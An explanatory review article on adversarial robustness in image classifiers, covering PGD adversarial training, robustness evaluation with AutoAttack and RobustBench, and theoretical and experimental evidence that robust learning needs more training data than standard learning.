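# Forecasts that adversarially robust learning needs far more training data

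## What is adversarial robustness, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from labeled examples. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs but far more on pictures that someone has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label despite such changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described this weakness in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error and found barely perceptible changes that altered the label it returned. A second network trained on different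 pictures could also misclassify the same altered image.

Researchers have offered many explanations. One, from 2018, is that networks may be fragile partly because learning to be robust takes many more examples than learning to be accurate. Checking that idea against later results requires a trustworthy measure of robustness, which the field lacked for several years.

### The budget and the two accuracies

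A color image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, usually running from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on small images measures that change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the range. Researchers chose budgets of this size so that the image's true label should stay the same. They also normally assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network completely.

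Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter. A test image x with label y counts only if the classifier f returns y for every permitted change δ:

$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad \text{for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the input unchanged. High robust accuracy also takes more than stable answers. A program that labels every input "horse" gives the same answer under any attack, but it scores only 10% on a test with ten equally common classes.

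Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the model must classify an image correctly for all changes within the budget. A 32-by-32 color image holds 3,072 numbers, and a budget of 8 leaves seventeen whole-number settings for each, so nobody can try every combination. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, an evaluator runs an attack and counts the image as a success if the attack finds no adversarial example, although a better attack might have found one. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Methods that prove no attack can succeed give a lower bound, called certified accuracy, which is often well below the true figure.

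Much of the evidence comes from three collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all close to pure black or pure white. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, with more than 600,000 training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attacker. This makes CIFAR-10 convenient for studying robustness, because ordinary errors account for very little of the shortfall in accuracy under attack.

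### Training on attacked images

The defense that has lasted is adversarial training: attack the training images afresh at each step, and teach the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

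Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the change within the budget that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses small. Ordinary training is the special case in which ε is zero.

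Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step of PGD is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase or decrease in each number in the image would raise the loss. Taking the sign keeps this direction and discards the magnitude, so every number moves by the same amount α. The clip then reduces any total change larger than the budget to the budget. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. Suppose one number in the image is 120 and the random start moves it to 123. If the gradient stays positive for that number, the first two steps take it to 125 and 127. The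 third would take it to 129, one more than the budget allows, so the clip returns it to 128. After the seventh step, the network trains on the resulting image with its original label.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already introduced a one-step version of this attack, the fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget at once. It takes little compute, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on it at large budgets overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD. With ten steps of PGD, each round of training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

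PGD could stop at a poor solution, since the loss has many peaks within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network trained against PGD would resist all of them.

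Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% standard accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack, a difference due entirely to the number of steps. On MNIST, with a much larger perturbation budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, the corresponding network still reached 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

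### Why early scores collapsed

PGD relies on a usable gradient, and a defense can remove it without making the classifier any safer. Rounding the pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, random transformations of the input make it noisy, and very long chains of computation can make it vanish or explode. In each case adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue for machine learning. Seven depended on this effect, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

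Several defenses passed the image through a filter that had no useful gradient but whose output closely resembled its input. Athalye and colleagues used a simple method to attack these defenses. They ran the filter as usual but computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing. In the same evaluation, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues still had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Showing that a defense is robust means showing that no attack works, so a single successful attack refutes the claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out guidelines for testing defenses and noted that other researchers soon refuted most papers that proposed one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defenses, even though the inventors had tried to design attacks against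 their own methods.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice can leave the attack stuck. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also depends on the scale of the network's raw outputs. When a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stalls. They showed that dividing a published CIFAR-10 network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again. On the original outputs, even an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, while a fuller set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

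That set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a form of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

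Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly against all four attacks. Users have no settings to tune, so they can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones, whether deliberately or by accident. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for thirteen.

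RobustBench, which followed later in 2020, is a public leaderboard built on this test. Its organizers rerun AutoAttack on submitted models and mark those that used extra training data, which they regard as a clear advantage. They exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random behavior or an internal optimization loop, because no standard attack measures these reliably. These exclusions only partly address the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate a proper attack on an arbitrary defense, because AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules. One such network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack several times reduced it to 7.40%. The software now issues a warning when Square Attack succeeds on images that the gradient-based attacks missed, and the leaderboard also lists the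 lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for a model.

AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the common standard in 2026, but in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object to ranking models at a single perturbation budget (ε). Nearly every defense changed rank when they varied ε. A leaderboard score is best read as a measure of robustness to changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, not of robustness in general.

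The change of test also makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" originally meant accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size, and papers from 2018 and 2019 mostly use it that way. No fixed correction converts those figures to AutoAttack figures. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 47.04% and measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. A 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with additional images, fell from 62.5% to 59.53%, and the highest reported figure in the same comparison fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The more careful PGD test that Bartoldson and colleagues use, with 40 steps and a different loss, gives figures only about one point higher than AutoAttack. Comparing the 47% from 2018 with the 75.28% that Bunzel lists for the most robust CIFAR-10 model therefore mixes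 two tests, and the 2018 figure to use for an AutoAttack comparison is about 44%.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. A dataset large enough to give 90% accuracy on unmodified images may be much too small to give 90% under attack. Researchers who proposed defenses had mostly assumed, without saying so, that the same training set would be enough for both.

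Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) questioned that assumption in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2017 training method. The team first used that method to train networks against PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tracked the error on both training and test images. On MNIST the two errors stayed close together, and the network reached around 90% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network learned to classify almost every training image correctly even under attack, but it managed only 47% on attacked test images, which was then the best published result. Its standard accuracy on the test set was about 87%.

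The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set. Here it was about 50 points. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the 50,000 training images, and training had found weights that made it so, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images. Ordinary training of a well-tuned network on the same images rarely produces a gap close to this size.

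Part of the gap came from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust test error throughout training. It fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each update. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on the training images kept falling. Stopping at the lowest point would have made the final test error about eight percentage points lower, but the network would still have misclassified more than two in five attacked test images. Schmidt and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that CIFAR-10 might not contain enough images to train a standard network robustly, which could explain the remaining error.

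## Why would robust learning need more data than ordinary learning?

The 50-point robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 could come from the training method, the network or the data. Experiments on photographs can't easily separate these causes, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. Schmidt and colleagues therefore analyzed artificial data whose distribution they chose, and calculated how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. They proved that for data with Gaussian noise, robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the method. For data made only of two extreme values, like pure black and pure white, one extra processing step removed the difference.

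### The Gaussian model

An example in this model is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

The vector μ is the mean of class +1, and −μ is the mean of class −1. Each coordinate of the noise vector g is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The length of μ is √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. The learner is given n labeled examples and every detail of the setup except μ, and must return a rule for labeling new examples.

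Each coordinate carries very little information about the label. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 10 and every entry of μ is 1. Guessing the label from the sign of a single coordinate is right only 54% of the time. Using the sign of the sum of all 10,000 coordinates works far better. The sum averages +10,000 for one class and −10,000 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 1,000, so its sign is almost always correct because each average is ten standard deviations from zero.

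This sum is a simple case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. The total, written ⟨w, x⟩ for weights w, is the classifier's score. Using the entries of μ as the weights would label almost every example correctly, but the learner doesn't know μ and has to estimate them.

### One example is enough without an attacker

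The crudest estimate uses a single example. If its label is +1, the learner takes its coordinates as the weights, and if its label is −1, the learner flips their signs first. Either way the weights are w = μ + σg. For a new example of class +1 with its own noise g′, the score is

$$\langle w, x\rangle = \|\mu\|^2 + \sigma\langle \mu,\, g+g'\rangle + \sigma^2\langle g, g'\rangle$$

The term ‖μ‖² equals d and pushes the score toward the right answer. The middle term is random, with a typical size of about σ√d. The last term multiplies one example's noise by the other's and is typically about σ²√d, so it is the most likely to cause an error when σ is large. It stays well below d as long as σ is less than a small constant times d^(1/4). The fourth root of d appears throughout the analysis because it is the largest order of noise at which one example is enough.

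Schmidt and colleagues proved that in this regime the one-example classifier has a standard error of at most 1%, except for rare draws of the training example. The constant in their proof is conservative. With 10,000 coordinates, the proof guarantees 1% error only for σ up to about 0.93, while a direct calculation puts the limit near 6.5.

### The requirement under attack

An attacker can now change every coordinate by up to ε. The entries of μ are about 1 in size, so an ε of 0.25 lets the attacker cancel roughly a quarter of the signal in each coordinate. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier using the true μ has robust error close to zero in high dimensions for any ε up to one half. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only obstacle is finding it from limited data.

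More examples give a better estimate of μ. The learner can average them, after flipping the signs of those labeled −1:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this sample-mean classifier has a robust error of at most 1% when trained on at least 64ε²√d examples, for budgets ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, if the constant in σ is small enough. For smaller budgets, one example is still enough.

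Their main theorem is a lower bound, which rules out anything much better. Draw each entry of μ from a standard normal distribution, and let σ be a constant times d^(1/4). Then for every learning algorithm, the expected robust error is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right) \quad \text{whenever} \quad n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where c is a constant. An error of one half is what a program gets by giving every input the same label, so a learner with fewer examples than this does essentially no better than one that ignores its input. The theorem places no limit on computing power or on the type of model, so it covers neural networks of any size trained in any way.

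Together, the two results show that ordinary learning needs one example however large d is, while robust learning with a fixed budget needs a number that grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor. A hundred times as many coordinates therefore require roughly ten times as many examples for robust learning.

The model assumes that ordinary learning needs one example only for convenience. Carmon and colleagues increased the noise so that ordinary learning takes about n₀ examples, and robust learning then takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. This factor shrinks as the ordinary task needs more examples relative to its dimension d. They also proved that, in this model, the additional examples don't need labels.

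### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof depends on what the learner still doesn't know after seeing the data. The usual way to analyze a learner is to fix μ and ask what data it produces. Schmidt and colleagues reversed this order: they fixed the data and asked which values of μ remained plausible. Because both μ and the noise are Gaussian, the answer is another Gaussian distribution, centered at

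$$m = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\hat{w}$$

The vector m is the learner's best guess at μ. When n is much smaller than σ², the fraction in front is small and pulls every entry of m close to zero, even though the true entries are about 1 in size. Given only the training data, a new example of class +1 comes from a round cloud of points centered at m, and one of class −1 comes from an identical cloud centered at −m.

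If every entry of m is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from every example of class +1 and add m to every example of class −1. Both clouds are then centered at zero and indistinguishable, so any rule the learner chose labels the same share p of each class as +1. Its error rate is 1 − p on class +1 and p on class −1, which averages to one half.

The shift m depends only on the training data, so the attacker can compute it without looking at the classifier. The same shift works on every example of a class and against every learner given those data. Schmidt and colleagues compared this with how adversarial examples transfer between real networks. The argument also applies when nobody tampers with individual examples but the mean of each class moves by up to ε between training and testing.

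What remains is to find how many examples it takes before some entry of m exceeds ε. Averaged over all possible data, each entry of m is normal with standard deviation √(n/(n+σ²)). The expected robust error is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\;\mathbb{P}_{v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)}\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon\right]$$

The largest of d standard normal numbers is about √(2 ln d) in size, so the attack succeeds until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). The published bound has an 8 instead of the 2 to allow for unusually large entries. Since σ² is proportional to √d, this threshold matches the theorem's ε²√d/log d up to a constant factor.

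The logarithm appears because the proof requires the attacker to cancel every entry of m, including the largest. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and one training example, the entries of m have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A budget of 0.25 can cancel 98.8% of them, but the largest is around 0.4, so the attack in the proof fails and the bound gives no information. An attacker who can cancel nearly all the evidence still does great damage, however. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, accounted for such partial cancellation and calculated the exact minimum error of any learner in this model for every n. Their result closed the logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds and showed that the requirement is of order ε²√d.

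The 2018 bound is best read as describing how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension d. With σ = d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, its explicit version requires more than one example only when d reaches about 3.8 million. The bound also averages over randomly drawn mean vectors μ. Some vectors must be hard for any given algorithm, but an algorithm that starts with the right knowledge about μ can succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires, which matters when applying the bound to real images.

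### The robust error of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best move has a simple formula, so its robust error can be calculated exactly. An example counts as correct when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. A change δ adds y⟨w, δ⟩ to this quantity, and the attacker wants that addition to be as negative as possible. Each coordinate contributes yw_iδ_i, which is lowest when δ_i has size ε and the opposite sign to yw_i. The total reduction is then

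$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The fast gradient sign method follows the same rule. It finds the worst change exactly for a linear classifier but only approximates it for a neural network.

Before the attack, y⟨w, x⟩ is normally distributed with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The attacked example is misclassified when this number falls below ε‖w‖₁. The probability of that is

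$$\text{robust error} = \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - \langle w,\mu\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Carmon and colleagues used this formula, as did Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error. A classifier is robust when its average score is large compared with both the noise and the sum of the sizes of its weights.

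### A worked example

In this example, d = 10,000, σ = 10, the budget is 0.25 and every entry of the mean vector is 1. The learner uses the sample-mean classifier, so each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 10/√n. The table gives typical values. The average score varies between training sets, by about 10% with one training example and by less with more.

| Training examples | Average score | Reduction by the attacker | Spread of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
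|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,047 | 10,050 | 16.0% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,621 | 3,317 | 0.13% | 15.4% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 4,478 | 2,236 | 0.0004% | 0.68% |
| μ known exactly | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one example, the classifier is right on 84% of ordinary inputs but only 16% of inputs under attack, which is worse than always answering +1. With ten examples, it makes about one mistake in 780 ordinary inputs, so someone who tested it without an attacker might consider the problem solved. An attacker could still cause a mistake on about one input in seven. Bringing the typical robust error below 1% takes 24 examples, compared with 6 for the standard error.

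The column for the attacker's reduction shows the reason for the difference. With one example, the average weight is about 8 in size, although the true value is 1, because most of each weight is noise copied from the training example. These errors do limited harm on ordinary inputs, because some raise the score and others lower it, and across 10,000 coordinates they largely cancel. The attacker matches each change to the sign of the weight, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Robust accuracy therefore requires estimating the individual weights fairly well, while ordinary accuracy requires only that the weights point roughly in the right direction overall.

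The difference between 6 and 24 examples is a modest factor of four, but the factor grows with the dimension d. If σ stays at d^(1/4) and the budget at 0.25, then with a million coordinates the sample-mean classifier still needs 6 examples for a standard error of 1%, but 81 for a robust error of 1%. With 100 million coordinates, it needs 6 and about 520. In theory, the robust requirement rises tenfold for every hundredfold increase in d. It rises by less here because part of it comes from ordinary noise, but that part matters less as d increases, so the rise approaches tenfold at still larger sizes.

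These figures describe one learning rule, and they also depend on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. When the mean is all ones, the attacker can cancel part of the signal in every coordinate. If the mean's whole length of 100 lay in a single coordinate instead, an attacker facing a classifier that used the true μ could reduce its average score of 10,000 by only 25. Dan and colleagues constructed two Gaussian distributions that are equally easy for ordinary classification and differ only in how the mean is spread. Against the same attacker, no classifier exceeds 50% robust accuracy when the mean is evenly spread, but nearly perfect robust accuracy is possible when the mean is concentrated and d is large.

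They also pointed out that the sample-mean classifier isn't the best choice in general. With unlimited data, its weights converge to μ, which is optimal without an attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the optimal robust weights for this kind of attack. Each entry of μ moves toward zero by ε, and entries smaller than ε become zero because the attacker can erase them completely. In the all-ones example, this turns every 1 into 0.75, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so the sample mean approaches the best robust classifier there.

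### When thresholding removes the gap

The Gaussian result is hard to reconcile with the small robust generalization gap on MNIST, so Schmidt and colleagues built their Bernoulli model to explain the difference. They made every coordinate either +1 or −1 to mimic MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. Each class has its own pattern of signs, θ for one and −θ for the other. Each coordinate of an example matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ, so a smaller τ makes the task harder. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for a standard error below 1%.

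Linear classifiers have the same trouble with an attacker as before. If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate matches its pattern 60% of the time. A classifier whose weights are the coordinates of one training example gives new examples an average score of about 400, with a spread of about 98, so its ordinary error is roughly 0.002%. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can reduce the score by 1,500, which is enough to defeat the classifier on practically every input. Averaging about 30 examples brings the robust error below 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when the budget is comparable to τ, a linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples here, up to a logarithmic factor. For budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier gets its robust error below one sixth, even with unlimited data.

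A slightly different classifier avoids the problem. Before computing the score, it replaces every number that is zero or more with +1 and every negative number with −1. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can turn a +1 into anything from 0.85 to 1.15, and this step turns all of these back into +1. For any budget below 1, it restores the original example exactly, whatever the attack, so the robust error equals the standard error and one training example is enough.

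Thresholding offers no such protection in the Gaussian model, where coordinates can take any value and many lie so close to zero that a small change can flip their sign. The theorem shows that no other processing step would remove the need for more data either. The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker, but the number of examples needed for robust learning differs by a factor of order √d. The number needed for good standard accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the number needed for robust accuracy, which also depends on the fine structure of the data and on whether the classifier can exploit it.

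### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues then tested the prediction on real images by shrinking the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They drew random subsets with equal numbers from every class, starting at around 1,000 images, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones. On each subset they trained ordinary networks and networks hardened against PGD at several budgets, then attacked all the networks with 20 steps of PGD. In the published version, the test budgets go up to 0.3 of the pixel range on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. They kept the best accuracy any network reached for each combination of subset size and test budget, to measure the limits of the data rather than those of a particular network.

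On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more images with an attacker than without one. SVHN showed this most clearly because it has enough images for the accuracy curves to level off. Standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did, so a developer who looked only at standard accuracy would have concluded too early that more images wouldn't help.

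CIFAR-10 allows a weaker comparison because the best robust accuracy was still 47%, so nobody could say how many images would give 80%. The experiments support the claim that robust learning needs more data, but they can't test whether that need grows with dimension at the theorem's √d rate, because the images in each dataset have a fixed number of pixels.

The Bernoulli model made a more specific prediction, that thresholding should reduce the need for data on nearly black-and-white images. To test it, the team replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed filters, where t is the threshold and pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white:

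$$\max(0,\; x-t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; 1-x-t)$$

The left filter returns zero for every pixel within t of black, and the right filter returns zero for every pixel within t of white. Small changes near either extreme therefore disappear from one of the two channels. The threshold t was 0.1 for ordinarily trained networks and equal to the training budget for adversarially trained ones.

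Schmidt and colleagues found that networks with these filters needed far fewer images to reach good robust accuracy on MNIST. At a budget of 0.1, the filters brought even ordinary training close to the best robust accuracy known at the time. The original network could have learned such filters by itself, and earlier work had found that adversarially trained MNIST networks do, so fixing them in advance only removed the need to learn them from the data. These MNIST results come from PGD attacks alone, while the theorem for the Bernoulli model covers all attacks.

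The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The model predicts this too, since the pixels of color photographs take values across the whole range and a threshold can't restore their original values after an attack.

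## What did the theory predict for real images, and did later theory agree?

The 2018 theorem covers Gaussian data, and the experiments covered three collections of small images. For photographs in general, Schmidt and colleagues only postulated that robust classifiers are hard to train "at least partially" because robust learning needs more data. They disagreed with Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, who had proved limits on robustness that hold even with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues objected that those limits would also apply to human vision, although people easily recognize most images that fool a network. They believed that a robust classifier for photographs exists but that researchers lack the data to find it.

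### Five predictions

The argument leads to five predictions about real images. They differ in how much support they had in 2018.

| Prediction | Support in 2018 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) More data keeps raising robust accuracy after standard accuracy has leveled off | Observed on SVHN | Both accuracies level off at the same training-set size |
| (b) Better algorithms alone stall on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images | Postulated from the 50-point robust generalization gap | A new training method gains a lot on the same images |
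| (c) Prior information can replace data | Proved for two-valued data and observed on MNIST, with thresholding | Networks with suitable built-in knowledge need just as many images |
| (d) The need for extra data varies by dataset | Proved for two artificial models, observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Robustness costs about the same multiple of data everywhere |
| (e) The need grows with the dimension of the data | Proved for Gaussian data only | Larger images need no more extra data than small ones |

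Schmidt and colleagues limited their prediction about CIFAR-10 to current approaches and standard convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers at the time. They didn't specify when progress should stop, how high robust accuracy could get, or how many images would be enough.

This caution makes (b) hard to refute. If a new network design scored much higher on the same 50,000 images because it had knowledge about images built in, the result would support (c) rather than count against (b). The thresholding filters on MNIST worked this way, and Schmidt and colleagues concluded from them that architecture is crucial when examples are few. A fair test of (b) therefore has to change the training method while keeping the images and the type of network fixed.

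### Why the formula gives no number for CIFAR-10

It is tempting to put CIFAR-10's values into the theorem: d = 3,072 and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Gaussian model, one training example is enough for any budget up to

$$\tfrac14 d^{-1/4} = \tfrac14 \cdot 3072^{-1/4} \approx 0.034$$

Taken literally, the theorem therefore requires only one training image. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on 50,000, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

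The literal reading uses the wrong units. In the Gaussian model, each entry of the class mean is about 1 in size, so a budget of 0.031 cancels only 3% of the signal. Pixels have no such scale, and the comparable quantity would be half the difference between two classes' average pictures, such as horses and trucks, at a given pixel. If those averages differed by 0.4 of the pixel range everywhere, the signal would be 0.2 and the budget would be about 16% of it. With that fraction as ε, the formula for the sample-mean classifier, 64ε²√d, would give 87 examples. If the averages differed by only a quarter of the range, the budget would be a quarter of the signal, the most the formula covers, and the result would be 222 examples, which is still less than half a percent of CIFAR-10.

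Changing the units doesn't fix this, because photographs are not noisy copies of one average picture per class. Averaging a horse facing left with a horse facing right produces a blur, so the difference between class averages greatly understates how easily people tell horses from trucks.

The more general factor of Carmon and colleagues, ε²√(d/n₀), also fails to predict the extra data requirement found in experiments. With d = 3,072 and a perturbation budget of a quarter of the signal, and ignoring constants, it exceeds 1 only if ordinary learning takes fewer than about 12 examples. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes thousands of images, so the formula would predict that robust training needs no extra data.

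The theory does predict how the number of examples grows with image size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in larger datasets, has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so under the √d rule it would require seven times as many examples. Even this is only a rough guide, because the model assumes independent noise in every coordinate, while neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

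Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons why real images might need fewer examples than the bound implies. The first is that the noise σ may be much smaller than the theorem assumes. The lower bound is proportional to σ², so half the noise means a quarter of the data. The second is that a learner may have prior information about what real photographs look like. Convolutional networks already contain some, since they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Researchers usually prefer to let a network learn such structure from data, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this preference may make networks less robust.

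### Can more data make things worse?

Two theory papers from 2020 have titles that sound like refutations of the forecast. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary and a robust linear classifier on the same examples and compared their losses on unmodified test data. They proved that in the Gaussian model, more data can widen the gap between the two losses, though one might expect it to narrow. If the budget ε is larger than every entry of the class mean, the gap widens with every added example. If ε is smaller than every nonzero entry, the gap first widens and then shrinks toward zero. They found a similar pattern for two-valued data.

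The reason is that the robust learner discards weak signals more reliably when it has more data. It chooses each weight between −W and W to maximize the average score after the attack. This gives a coordinate a full-sized weight if its sample mean exceeds ε in size, and zero otherwise. Suppose the true mean is 1, the noise has standard deviation 2 and ε is 1.2. With 4 examples, the sample mean exceeds 1.2 by chance about 42% of the time. With 400 examples, that happens only 2% of the time, so the learner nearly always discards the coordinate. This is the right choice under attack, because the attacker can reverse what the coordinate indicates, but it lowers performance on unmodified data.

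Budgets this large fall outside the 2018 forecast, which concerns problems that some classifier can solve robustly. For smaller budgets the result does overlap with the forecast, but Chen and colleagues measured a linear loss instead of robust error. Their loss is the negative of the score, so it penalizes a classifier for being right by a smaller margin. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 10 and a budget of 0.25, their theorem implies that the gap widens until at least 150 examples. A direct calculation for their learner shows that the gap grows about eightfold between 25 and 150 examples, while the robust error falls from about 6% to practically zero.

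Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, dropped the comparison with an ordinary classifier and followed the robust learner's own loss on unmodified data. They found three patterns:

- When the budget is small compared with the signal, every added example helps.
- When the budget is slightly below the signal, the loss falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the budget approaches the signal.
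- When the budget equals or exceeds the signal, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

They also built a small two-dimensional problem to check that the linear loss wasn't responsible. There they counted misclassifications instead, and proved that when perturbations are large, more data always reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs.

Neither paper contradicts the forecast that more data raises robust accuracy. In the Gaussian model with linear loss, one can calculate the same learner's expected loss under attack, and it falls with every added example, whatever the attack budget. But the two papers undermine the broader hope that enough data will always restore the performance that robust training loses on ordinary inputs.

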